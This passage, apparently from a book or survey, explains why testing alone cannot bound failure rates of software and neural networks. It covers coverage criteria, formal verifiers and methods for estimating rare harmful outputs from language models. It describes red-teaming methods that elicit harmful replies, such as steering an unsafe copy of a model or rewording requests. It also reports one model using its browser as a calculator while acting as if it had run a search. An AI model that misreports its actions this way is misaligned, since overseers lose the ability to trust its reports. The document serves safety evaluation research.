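Three billion hours of testing would take one unit about 340,000 years, or a thousand units running at once about 340 years. Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The usual targets for such software were failure probabilities between 10^−7 and 10^−9 for missions of one to ten hours. They examined two ways around the problem and rejected both.

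One approach was to use *reliability growth models*, which fit a curve to the times between failures as programmers find and correct faults, then extrapolate it. Butler and Finelli found that reaching the targets with these models still took far too much testing.

Another approach was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose tests show that each of two versions fails at most once in 10,000 hours, which takes 30,000 hours of testing per version without a failure. If the versions failed independently, both would fail in the same hour at most once in 100 million hours. But the teams may make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and then multiplying the two failure rates gives the wrong answer. Checking that the versions fail together so rarely requires watching the pair for about 300 million hours, so the approach saves no testing.

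Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). A tester who starts with no idea of the failure rate, and treats every value as equally plausible, should give the system a t/(t + s) chance of surviving another s hours after t hours without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 91% chance of surviving 100 more, a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000, and about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving another billion. The tester could claim more only by starting with a strong belief that the software is good, and that belief would need evidence too. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini recalled that requirements of less than 10^−9 failures per hour or per cycle had prompted the 1993 paper. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood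 called the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

These arguments apply to a tester who sees only whether the system fails. They don't rule out evidence from inside the system, and a NASA page that Butler curated concluded that developers of life-critical systems had "no choice" but to use formal methods, which developed from Hoare's and Dijkstra's proofs. Someone who vouches for a trained network faces the same statistical limits on testing, but usually has no specification to prove that the network meets.

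### When the conditions fail

Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested the same-source condition in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Hoeffding's margin is about 0.5 points for the 50,000 images on which researchers usually report ImageNet results. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images than on the original ones, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images.

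Recht and colleagues found that gains on the old images went with even larger gains on the new ones. Many had suspected that researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old images over almost a decade of use, which would have made the gains smaller on new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. That is also worrying, because they had carefully tried to copy a source of data and still ended up with a different one.

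Reusing a test set can still mislead badly when the set is small. If 1,000 models guess at random on 100 yes-or-no questions, the best of them will get about 66 right. Kawaguchi and colleagues' theorem accounts for this with a term for the number of candidates, but only if the developer counts every model the search could have reached, including those it never tried.

The prompts used to test language models are often very different from real queries, even at the start. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts scored about 0.18 for textual similarity with one another and about 0.06 with the real queries. This does not show that the test prompts differ from what attackers send, because there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. But without some assumption linking the test prompts to real queries, a clean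 test result puts no limit on harm in use.

Prompts are not independent when test writers produce many of them from one template. If prompts come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between replies within a group, a set of 2,100 carries roughly as much information as 1,100 independent prompts. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful replies to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The card does not give the number of harmful replies, so readers cannot work out the rate per reply, which is what users experience.

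Attackers break the same-source condition on purpose. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues searched for the small change to an image that would most increase a network's error, and found changes that people could hardly see but that made the network mislabel the image. A second network trained on different examples often mislabeled the same altered image. Researchers now call such inputs *adversarial examples*. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that they are so improbable that a random test set almost never contains one, but that they lie close to practically every ordinary image. A network can therefore have a tiny average error and still fail whenever someone searches for a failure near an ordinary image, and more random testing would not reveal this.

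### Estimating failures too rare to see

The rule of three treats each trial as a pass or fail. A tester can learn more from each prompt to a language model, because the model's replies are partly random, and a prompt that produced a harmless reply still has some probability of producing a harmful one.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that testing one reply per request can miss harmful behavior. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most likely words, 1.6% of the replies were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

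Sampling 10,000 replies per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*, an old method for estimating rare events:

1. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding to its internal signals a pattern that separates harmful examples from harmless ones.
2. They sample replies from the unsafe copy, and another model judges which ones are harmful.
3. They weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the unsafe copy.
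4. They add up the weights and divide by the number of replies.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the unsafe copy gives it half the time. Each such reply then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples from the copy are harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. In 500 samples from the original model, a tester would see no harmful reply about 95% of the time.

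The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They are correct on average over many runs, but a single estimate can be too low if the original model is sometimes harmful in a way that the unsafe copy seldom is. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. Angell and colleagues tried it only on small, fixed sets of prompts and on single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering.

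An estimate for one prompt is also a poor guide to the next. When another model reworded each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested, the probability of harm often changed by several powers of ten. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had already looked for a pattern in how the highest probability of harm from any one prompt rises with the number of prompts. Extreme value theory suggests that, far enough into the tail, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the logarithm of that probability by a roughly constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces harm once in a million (10^6) replies, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10^4). The exponent has shrunk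 by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the worst of 10,000 prompts will produce harm about once in 460 replies, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts of the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but covers only one of many ways to give the same instructions.

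The method replaces the missing trials with an assumption about the shape of the tail. It also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, which won't hold when attackers adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of at most a thousandfold. They expect the trend to continue to billions of prompts, but checking this directly would cost too much, which is why they forecast.

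OpenAI researchers have instead taken test prompts from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off past ChatGPT conversations after one of the user's messages and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the forecasts with the rates observed after release. Across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

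That figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though they did better for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed most. The worst error was in forecasting how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and the real software around the model, which engineers may be able to fix.

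The rule of three still applies when a test replays real conversations. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues propose to replay more of the risky conversations and then correct for the imbalance, much as importance sampling does. This would still miss a failure that depends on a new tool, because no conversation with the earlier model could have used that tool.

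## Software-testing methods for neural networks

A sample of past conversations, however large, contains only what users happened to send. Software engineers have the same problem with ordinary programs, and one of their remedies is to measure *coverage*, the share of a system's parts that a set of tests has exercised. If no test runs the line that handles leap years, for example, the tests can't find a mistake in it. From 2017, researchers tried to apply this practice to neural networks.

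The most familiar measure of software testing, the share of lines of code that the tests run, is useless for neural networks. A network's code multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, layer by layer, and it runs the same instructions whether the image shows a cat or a stop sign. The differences in behaviour come from the weights. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of code in each of fifteen networks, and that one input was enough for most of them.

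### Counting neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed measuring *neuron coverage*, the fraction of a network's units, or *neurons*, that at least one test activates. An input activates a neuron if the neuron's output exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0. With outputs scaled between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.75, the ten inputs that had run every line of code covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons. All 10,000 MNIST test images together covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks that read handwritten digits.

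Pei and colleagues also checked whether neuron activity reflects what is in the image. They used a network of 268 neurons, of which an image activated about 84. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, and two images of different digits shared 46. They concluded that neuron coverage estimates how many of the network's learned rules a test set has exercised. The figures show that different content activates different neurons, but not that each neuron stands for a rule.

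A very small network shows what the measure can miss. Suppose a vaccine fridge must stay between 2 and 8 °C, and a developer trains a network to sound an alarm outside that range. It has two hidden neurons, A and B, and one output neuron. Training leaves it in this state, where x is the temperature:

A = max(0, x − 10)
B = max(0, 2 − x)
output = A + B

The alarm sounds if the output is above 0. The training data happened to include no temperatures between 8 and 10, so training did not move A's cut-off from 10 down to 8.

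| Temperature | A | B | Output | Network's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | alarm | alarm |
| −5 | 0 | 7 | 7 | alarm | alarm |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no alarm | no alarm |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no alarm | alarm |

Test inputs of 20 °C and −5 °C activate all three neurons, so neuron coverage is 100%, and the network answers both correctly. But at 9 °C it gives no alarm, and the vaccine spoils. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports the same problem in real networks, where testing still found errors in unusual cases after coverage had reached 100%.

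Counting neurons more carefully would not help, because all three have the same outputs at 9 °C as at 5 °C. Any measure based only on neuron outputs will treat the two temperatures as the same test. The network never learned the distinction, so no neuron represents it. Line coverage has a similar gap in ordinary software, since it cannot reveal a line that the programmer forgot to write.

### How DeepXplore searches

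DeepXplore is also a tool that generates tests. It needs no correct labels, because it takes several networks trained for the same task and looks for inputs on which they disagree:

1. Take an unlabelled input, such as a photograph of a car, that all the networks classify in the same way.
2. Pick one network at random. The aim is to lower its confidence in the shared answer while keeping the others' confidence high.
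3. Pick a neuron that no test has activated yet. The further aim is to raise its output.
4. Compute how a small change to each pixel would affect both aims, rule out unrealistic changes, and alter the image by one small step in the best direction.
5. Repeat until the networks disagree. Then save the image, record which neurons it activated, and start again with another input until coverage reaches the target.

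The quantity that the search tries to increase is

(sum of the other networks' confidence) − λ₁ × (chosen network's confidence) + λ₂ × (new neuron's output)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the aims. Suppose three networks are each 90% confident that the image shows a car, and λ₁ is 1. The first two terms give 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If a few steps bring the confidences to 80%, 80% and 30%, they give 1.3.

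To keep images realistic, one rule limited the tool to brightening or darkening the whole picture. Others let it cover part of the picture with a rectangle or add small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens.

Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five tasks: reading digits, classifying photographs, steering a car, and detecting malicious PDF files and Android apps. From 2,000 starting inputs per network, their tool found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements. One steering network correctly turned left in a scene, but turned right into a guardrail when the scene was slightly darker.

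Pei and colleagues call these erroneous behaviours, but they counted disagreements, and nobody checked each one. When networks classify the same image differently, at least one of them must be wrong, but networks that agree may all be wrong. If several developers trained fridge alarms on the same temperatures, all the alarms could stay silent at 9 °C. Teams that write separate versions of a program can also make the same mistake.

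It is also unclear how much neuron coverage contributed. Pei and colleagues ran the search with and without the coverage term in three experiments on MNIST. Including the term raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements found by 10 to 14%. They argued that the disagreements found with the term were more varied, since the altered images lay 7 to 30% further from their starting images. But that distance measures how much the pixels changed, not how many separate faults the search exposed.

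Pei and colleagues labelled 100 of the inputs by majority vote among the networks, added them to the 60,000 MNIST training images, and trained the networks further. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than it did with the same number of random or adversarial inputs.

### Finer ways of counting

Neuron coverage records only whether a neuron was on or off. DeepGauge, a set of criteria from 2018, uses the lowest and highest outputs each neuron produced on the training data. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the definitions. *K-multisection coverage* divides each neuron's range into k parts and measures the share of parts the tests reached. *Boundary coverage* counts outputs below the training minimum or above the training maximum, and *strong activation coverage* counts only those above the maximum. *Top-k coverage* measures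 the share of neurons that were among the k most active in their layer at least once.

If the fridge's training temperatures went up to 30 °C, neuron A's outputs in training ranged from 0 to 20. Setting k to 10 divides that range into ten parts, and the tests at 20, −5 and 5 °C reach two of them. The tester would need eight more temperatures between 12 and 30 °C to reach the rest, and one above 30 °C to exceed the range. The network gets all of these right, so the tests still miss the fault at 9 °C.

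*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapted a rule from aviation, under which engineers must show that each condition in a program's decision can change the outcome on its own. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes the best-known version, *sign-sign coverage*, which looks at pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. For each pair, the tests must include two inputs between which both neurons switch on or off while no other neuron in the earlier layer switches. The fridge tests meet this standard because only A switches between 5 and 20 °C, only B switches between 5 and −5 °C, and the output switches both times.

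*Testing Deep Neural Networks* ranks its criteria as stronger than neuron coverage and DeepGauge's criteria because its criteria cover relations between neurons. They also require more computation, since a tester has to compare inputs in pairs, and a set of 5,000 tests contains about 12.5 million pairs.

*Surprise adequacy* (2019) compares tests with the training data. Its premise, as summarised in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), is that a good test set should be surprising relative to the training set. One version estimates how likely a test's pattern of neuron outputs is, given the patterns from training, and others measure how far the test's pattern is from those patterns. *Surprise coverage* measures how much of the range from familiar to surprising the tests span. These measures could flag a kind of photograph that was missing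 from the training data. They would not help with the fridge, because the pattern at 9 °C is the same as at every safe temperature.

Engineers can also use coverage to guide a search for test inputs, as they do when *fuzzing* ordinary programs. A fuzzer changes inputs at random and keeps those that increase coverage. *TensorFuzz* (2018) applied this method to neural networks.

### Testing against expectations

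Other methods from software engineering check answers instead of counting neurons. *Mutation testing* makes a small deliberate change to a program and checks whether any test then fails. If none does, the tests have a gap. DeepMutation (2018) applied this to networks by altering the training data, the training program or the finished weights. The studies of expert systems planted faults in a similar way, but mainly to compare methods of finding them.

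Mutation testing can expose the fridge's fault. If a tester changes A's cut-off from 10 to 9, the network gives the same answers as before for the test temperatures 20, −5 and 5, so the change goes unnoticed. To tell the two versions apart, the tester needs a temperature between 9 and 10, such as 9.5, and must decide what the right answer is. The right answer is an alarm, but the original network doesn't give one.

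Mutation testing is harder to use on networks with millions of weights, where many small changes affect almost no answers. Retraining on altered data is also complicated because training is partly random, so two networks differ even when trained on the same data.

*Metamorphic testing* helps when testers don't know the right answer for a new input but know how a change to the input should affect the answer. A tester can check a sine program without knowing any sines, because the sine of x must equal the sine of 180° − x. Similarly, a steering network's chosen direction should hardly change when the tester adds light fog to the image. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes how researchers tested driving networks by combining such image transformations with a search for higher neuron coverage. Using their tool, DeepTest, they reported thousands of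 erroneous behaviours in networks from a public self-driving competition.

A tester who uses this method writes a small part of the specification that the network lacks, and that part can be wrong. For example, a test may require the steering direction to stay the same when fog is added, but a sensible driver would change course or slow down in thick fog. Passing the tests also doesn't show that a network steers well, because one that always steers straight ahead passes every test that requires the direction to stay the same.

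For language, the best-known example is CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues presented in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). The tester lists abilities that a language system should have, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three kinds of test for each. For a system that classifies reviews as positive or negative, they could look like this:

- **Minimum functionality.** "The food was not good" must come out as negative.
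- **Invariance.** Replacing "Chicago" with "Dallas" in a review of a flight must not change the result.
- **Directional expectation.** Adding "I hated the seats" must not make the result more positive.

Templates turn each test idea into many sentences. In one study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not. These tests are based on the task rather than the network's structure, as were the function-based tests that did well on rule bases. A tester who read the fridge requirement would immediately try a temperature just above 8 °C.

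The results show which abilities are weak, but the tester chose the sentences, so the failure rate on the tests does not estimate how often the system will fail in use.

### The case against coverage

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Zenan Li and colleagues offered another explanation for the earlier successes. The finer criteria divide a network's possible states into a huge number of small regions. They found adversarial examples throughout these regions, while natural inputs were very sparse. A tool that searches for adversarial examples will therefore find errors and raise coverage at the same time, even if coverage does not help it find them. In preliminary experiments with natural inputs, they found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of its inputs that the network got wrong. DeepXplore's results fit this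 explanation, since its search found more disagreements without the coverage term.

Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They modified standard methods of generating adversarial examples to reward neuron coverage, then compared the resulting test sets. Test sets with higher coverage found fewer errors, contained images that were less natural, and produced wrong answers that favoured some classes over others. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), which proposes a different way of choosing neurons to activate, also concludes that high coverage does not indicate an effective test.

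*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared 100 networks on 25 measures and found a limited correlation between coverage and robustness. An attacker cannot easily alter a robust network's answers by changing the input slightly. The study is evidence against the idea that testing and retraining a network for high coverage makes it robust. It is weaker evidence on whether coverage helps testers find errors in a particular network, which Harel-Canada and colleagues examined.

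*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that high coverage may only show that the test data share the training data's biases, because it implies that the tests include many of the features the network learned in training. Better coverage measures would not remove this problem. In the fridge example, coverage cannot detect the temperatures missing from the training data.

### Replies to the critics

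Some researchers responded with measures closer to how a network decides. *NPC* (2022) argues that nobody knows how activating one more neuron relates to a new decision, and proposes covering the paths through the network that lead to its answers. Yuanyuan Yuan and colleagues (2023) proposed NLC, a criterion that accounts for the distribution of neuron outputs by measuring how widely the outputs in each layer vary and how they vary together.

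Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, showed that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. Two tests with outputs +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, so running more tests can lower the score.

Yuan and colleagues had proposed counting a new test only if it raises the score, which makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score stays at 100, but if +5 and −5 come first, it ends at 62.5. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the order made a difference of up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues accept that it could still guide a tool that generates tests. Two of the critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped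 to propose surprise adequacy, but readers can check the arithmetic in the example themselves.

Another response was to rank the tests instead of counting. DeepGini (2020) scores each input as 1 minus the sum of the squares of the probabilities that a classifier gives to the possible answers. If two answers get 50% each, the score is 0.5. If one gets 99% and the other 1%, it is about 0.02. Testers label the inputs with the highest scores first, because a network is more likely to be wrong when its probabilities are spread across several answers.

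Ranking test inputs by the network's uncertainty saves labelling work when unlabelled inputs are plentiful, but it puts the mistakes a network makes with confidence at the bottom of the list. The tests at the top are also deliberately unrepresentative, so Hoeffding's inequality cannot be applied to their error rate as if they were a random sample.

### Coverage in large language models

The first obstacle to applying coverage criteria to large language models is the models' size. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal states for 8,000 queries, about 0.0002% of the training data. At that rate, the full training data would take about 2.6 million terabytes. They therefore ruled out k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage, which need each neuron's range over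 the training data. They also ruled out surprise coverage, which compares each test with that data.

*LeCov* (2024) proposed testing criteria for language models. The criteria also cover the model's attention and uncertainty, and the paper used them to rank tests and guide the search for new ones.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, ran the broadest of these comparisons. They tested language models as large as the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 after fine-tuning them for narrower tasks such as sorting news stories. The smaller training sets made the range-based criteria practical to compute. For the classification tasks, they started with 5,000 inputs that a model answered correctly. They then added either 5,000 versions with harmless changes, such as "Htow" for "How", or 5,000 versions whose changes made the model answer wrongly.

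Coverage rose almost equally with the harmless and the harmful changes. In models of LLaMA-2's type, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 and 22.1 percentage points respectively, and across the criteria the difference averaged about 0.3%. A coverage report would therefore look nearly the same whether the new tests had exposed 5,000 errors or none. Coverage depended far more on the choice of threshold. On the same 5,000 original inputs, LLaMA-2's neuron coverage was 96.6% at a threshold of 0.25 and 37.1% at 0.75.

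Coverage did better at measuring variety. In 26 of 33 settings it ranked three test sets in the expected order, from varied real texts down to reworded copies of a few. The design follows Yuan and colleagues' evaluation of NLC. Kim and colleagues had objected that a more varied test set need not have higher coverage. The result is therefore good evidence that coverage tracks variety, but not that coverage makes a test set better at finding errors.

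Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a fuzzer. Each search produced 10,000 altered texts, and they counted those that made a model change its answer:

| What guided the search | Texts that changed the answer | Extra computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random changes) | 1,589 | none |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
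| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

Neuron coverage alone added 15 texts, which chance could easily produce. All three criteria together added 456, a real gain of more than a quarter. On text-generation tasks, the combined search took more than two extra hours of computing. Coverage may be worth the extra time as a guide to finding failures, but the experiment gives no reason to treat a high score as evidence that few failures remain.

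At least one developer uses a related measure for a different purpose. For *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained *sparse autoencoders* on the Qwen language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes a model's internal state as a short list of active features, here at most 50 or 100 from a dictionary of 32,000 or more. The features that a benchmark's questions activate indicate what the benchmark tests. If later questions activate few new features, the benchmark is repetitive, and if two benchmarks activate mostly the same features, a developer may need only one of them. One example of such overlap is a question about the percentage of thread spools that are blue and another about the percentage of socks that are red. The Qwen Team also uses the features to steer models, prepare data and guide further training, but not to decide whether a model is safe to release.

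## Formal verification of trained networks

A test checks one input at a time. Because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function, a program called a *verifier* can sometimes prove a statement about infinitely many inputs at once. The verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a limit on the output, and tries to prove that no input in the region pushes the output past the limit. It ends with a proof, a *counterexample* (an input that breaks the limit), or no answer because time ran out.

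For the fridge alarm, the region could be every temperature from 8.1 to 30 °C, and the requirement could be that the output is above 0. A verifier would return a counterexample such as 9 °C, which no coverage measure could identify. But someone first has to specify that the alarm must sound above 8 °C.

### Bounding a network with two neurons

Many verifiers are designed for neurons that compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z), as A and B in the fridge alarm do. For example, a network might have two such neurons, P = ReLU(x1 + x2) and Q = ReLU(x1 − x2), and the output y = P − Q. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and y must never be negative.

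The simplest method, *interval arithmetic*, tracks the lowest and highest value that each quantity could have:

1. x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, so P lies between 0 and 2.
2. x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so Q lies between 0 and 1.
3. y = P − Q therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

The output never leaves this range, but the range is too wide to prove the requirement. For y to reach −1, P would have to be 0 and Q would have to be 1, but P is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and Q is 1 only when x1 is 1. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible combination because it does not account for both neurons having the same inputs.

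Splitting the problem on the sign of x1 − x2 solves it:

- If x1 ≥ x2, Q equals x1 − x2, so y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2, which lies between 0 and 2.
- If x1 < x2, Q is 0, so y = x1 + x2, which also lies between 0 and 2.

The true range is 0 to 2, and the requirement holds. Once a verifier fixes whether each neuron is on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to bound. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300 on/off combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, which is too many to check one by one.

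### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) can skip most of the cases by extending the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily lets a neuron's output be inconsistent with its input, repairs these inconsistencies one by one, and splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

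The test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its advice came from a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers had compressed it into 45 networks that took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons in six hidden layers. It takes in five numbers about the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to "strong right". The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

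Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In a similar situation, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, violated in 35 | 23 hours |
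| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | proved for all | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| With an intruder near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

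The violation in the last row was a real fault. Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and the plan was to remove it by retraining. The 35 violations in the second row arose because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this behavior was acceptable, so the fault lay in the property and the problem was one of validation.

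Reluplex could also show how much the inputs can change before the advice changes. For one input, it proved that the advice stays the same if each of the five numbers changes by at most 0.025, and it found a change of at most 0.05 that alters the advice.

These proofs have a gap like the one in the proof about y := x + 1. Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on rounding errors did not guarantee correct results.

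### Why no verifier is always fast

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying such networks is *NP-complete*. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and a fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them. The standard way to prove this is to show that a fast verifier could also quickly solve a problem already known to be NP-complete, such as *3-SAT*. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause in a list true, where each clause has a form like "a or b or not c".

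A translation into a network can work like this. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The network adds up these values, so with m clauses the sum reaches m only if every clause is true. The inputs could also be fractions, so the network computes a penalty, a − ReLU(2a − 1), for each variable. The penalty is 0 if a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Asking whether any input gives a sum of m with no penalty is then the same as asking whether the clauses have a solution.

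The result concerns the worst case. On the collision-avoidance networks, the deepest chain of splits was well below 300 for every property.

### Bound propagation with branching

The fastest verifiers today propagate straight lines through the network instead of intervals. In the example, the input of Q lies between −1 and 1. Within that range ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, which joins its two end points. Putting this line in place of Q gives

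y ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = 0.5 × x1 + 1.5 × x2 − 0.5

The lowest value of the right-hand side is −0.5, compared with −1 from interval arithmetic, because the lines preserve some of the connection between P and Q. This bound is enough to prove y ≥ −0.6. To prove y ≥ 0, the verifier splits on Q. In each branch Q is exactly a straight line, and the bound rises to 0.

In this procedure, called *branch and bound*, the verifier starts with a bound that is quick to compute, stops if it is tight enough, and otherwise splits a neuron and repeats the process on both halves. Graphics processors can compute the bounds for many branches at once. The best-known tool, α,β-CROWN, also tightens the bounds by adjusting the slopes of its lines and using the constraints that each split adds.

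### What verifiers managed in 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers in a yearly competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, so the maximum score is 2,400.

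| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

The winner solved 94% of the problems, but this figure doesn't measure the share of useful properties that a verifier can prove, because the people who proposed the benchmarks chose problems of suitable difficulty. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 problems allow only one pixel to change. The benchmark for the robustness of vision transformers, which are related to the networks behind language models, uses two networks of at most 76,000 parameters each.

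The last column of the table matters for assurance because a verifier is itself a program with bugs. NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and Agate, a newcomer, gave 955, partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. The organisers usually do not know the right answers, so when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample that works. One benchmark avoids this problem by translating 3-SAT problems with known answers into networks, much as described above. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that an independent program can check, like those the developers of seL4 and CompCert already provide.

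For image classifiers, the usual measure is *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change up to a set size alters the answer. A size of 2/255 means that every colour value may move by up to 2 of its 255 steps. The competition's report includes results for networks trained with recent methods that make proofs easier.

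| Images and network | Allowed change | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, wider | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

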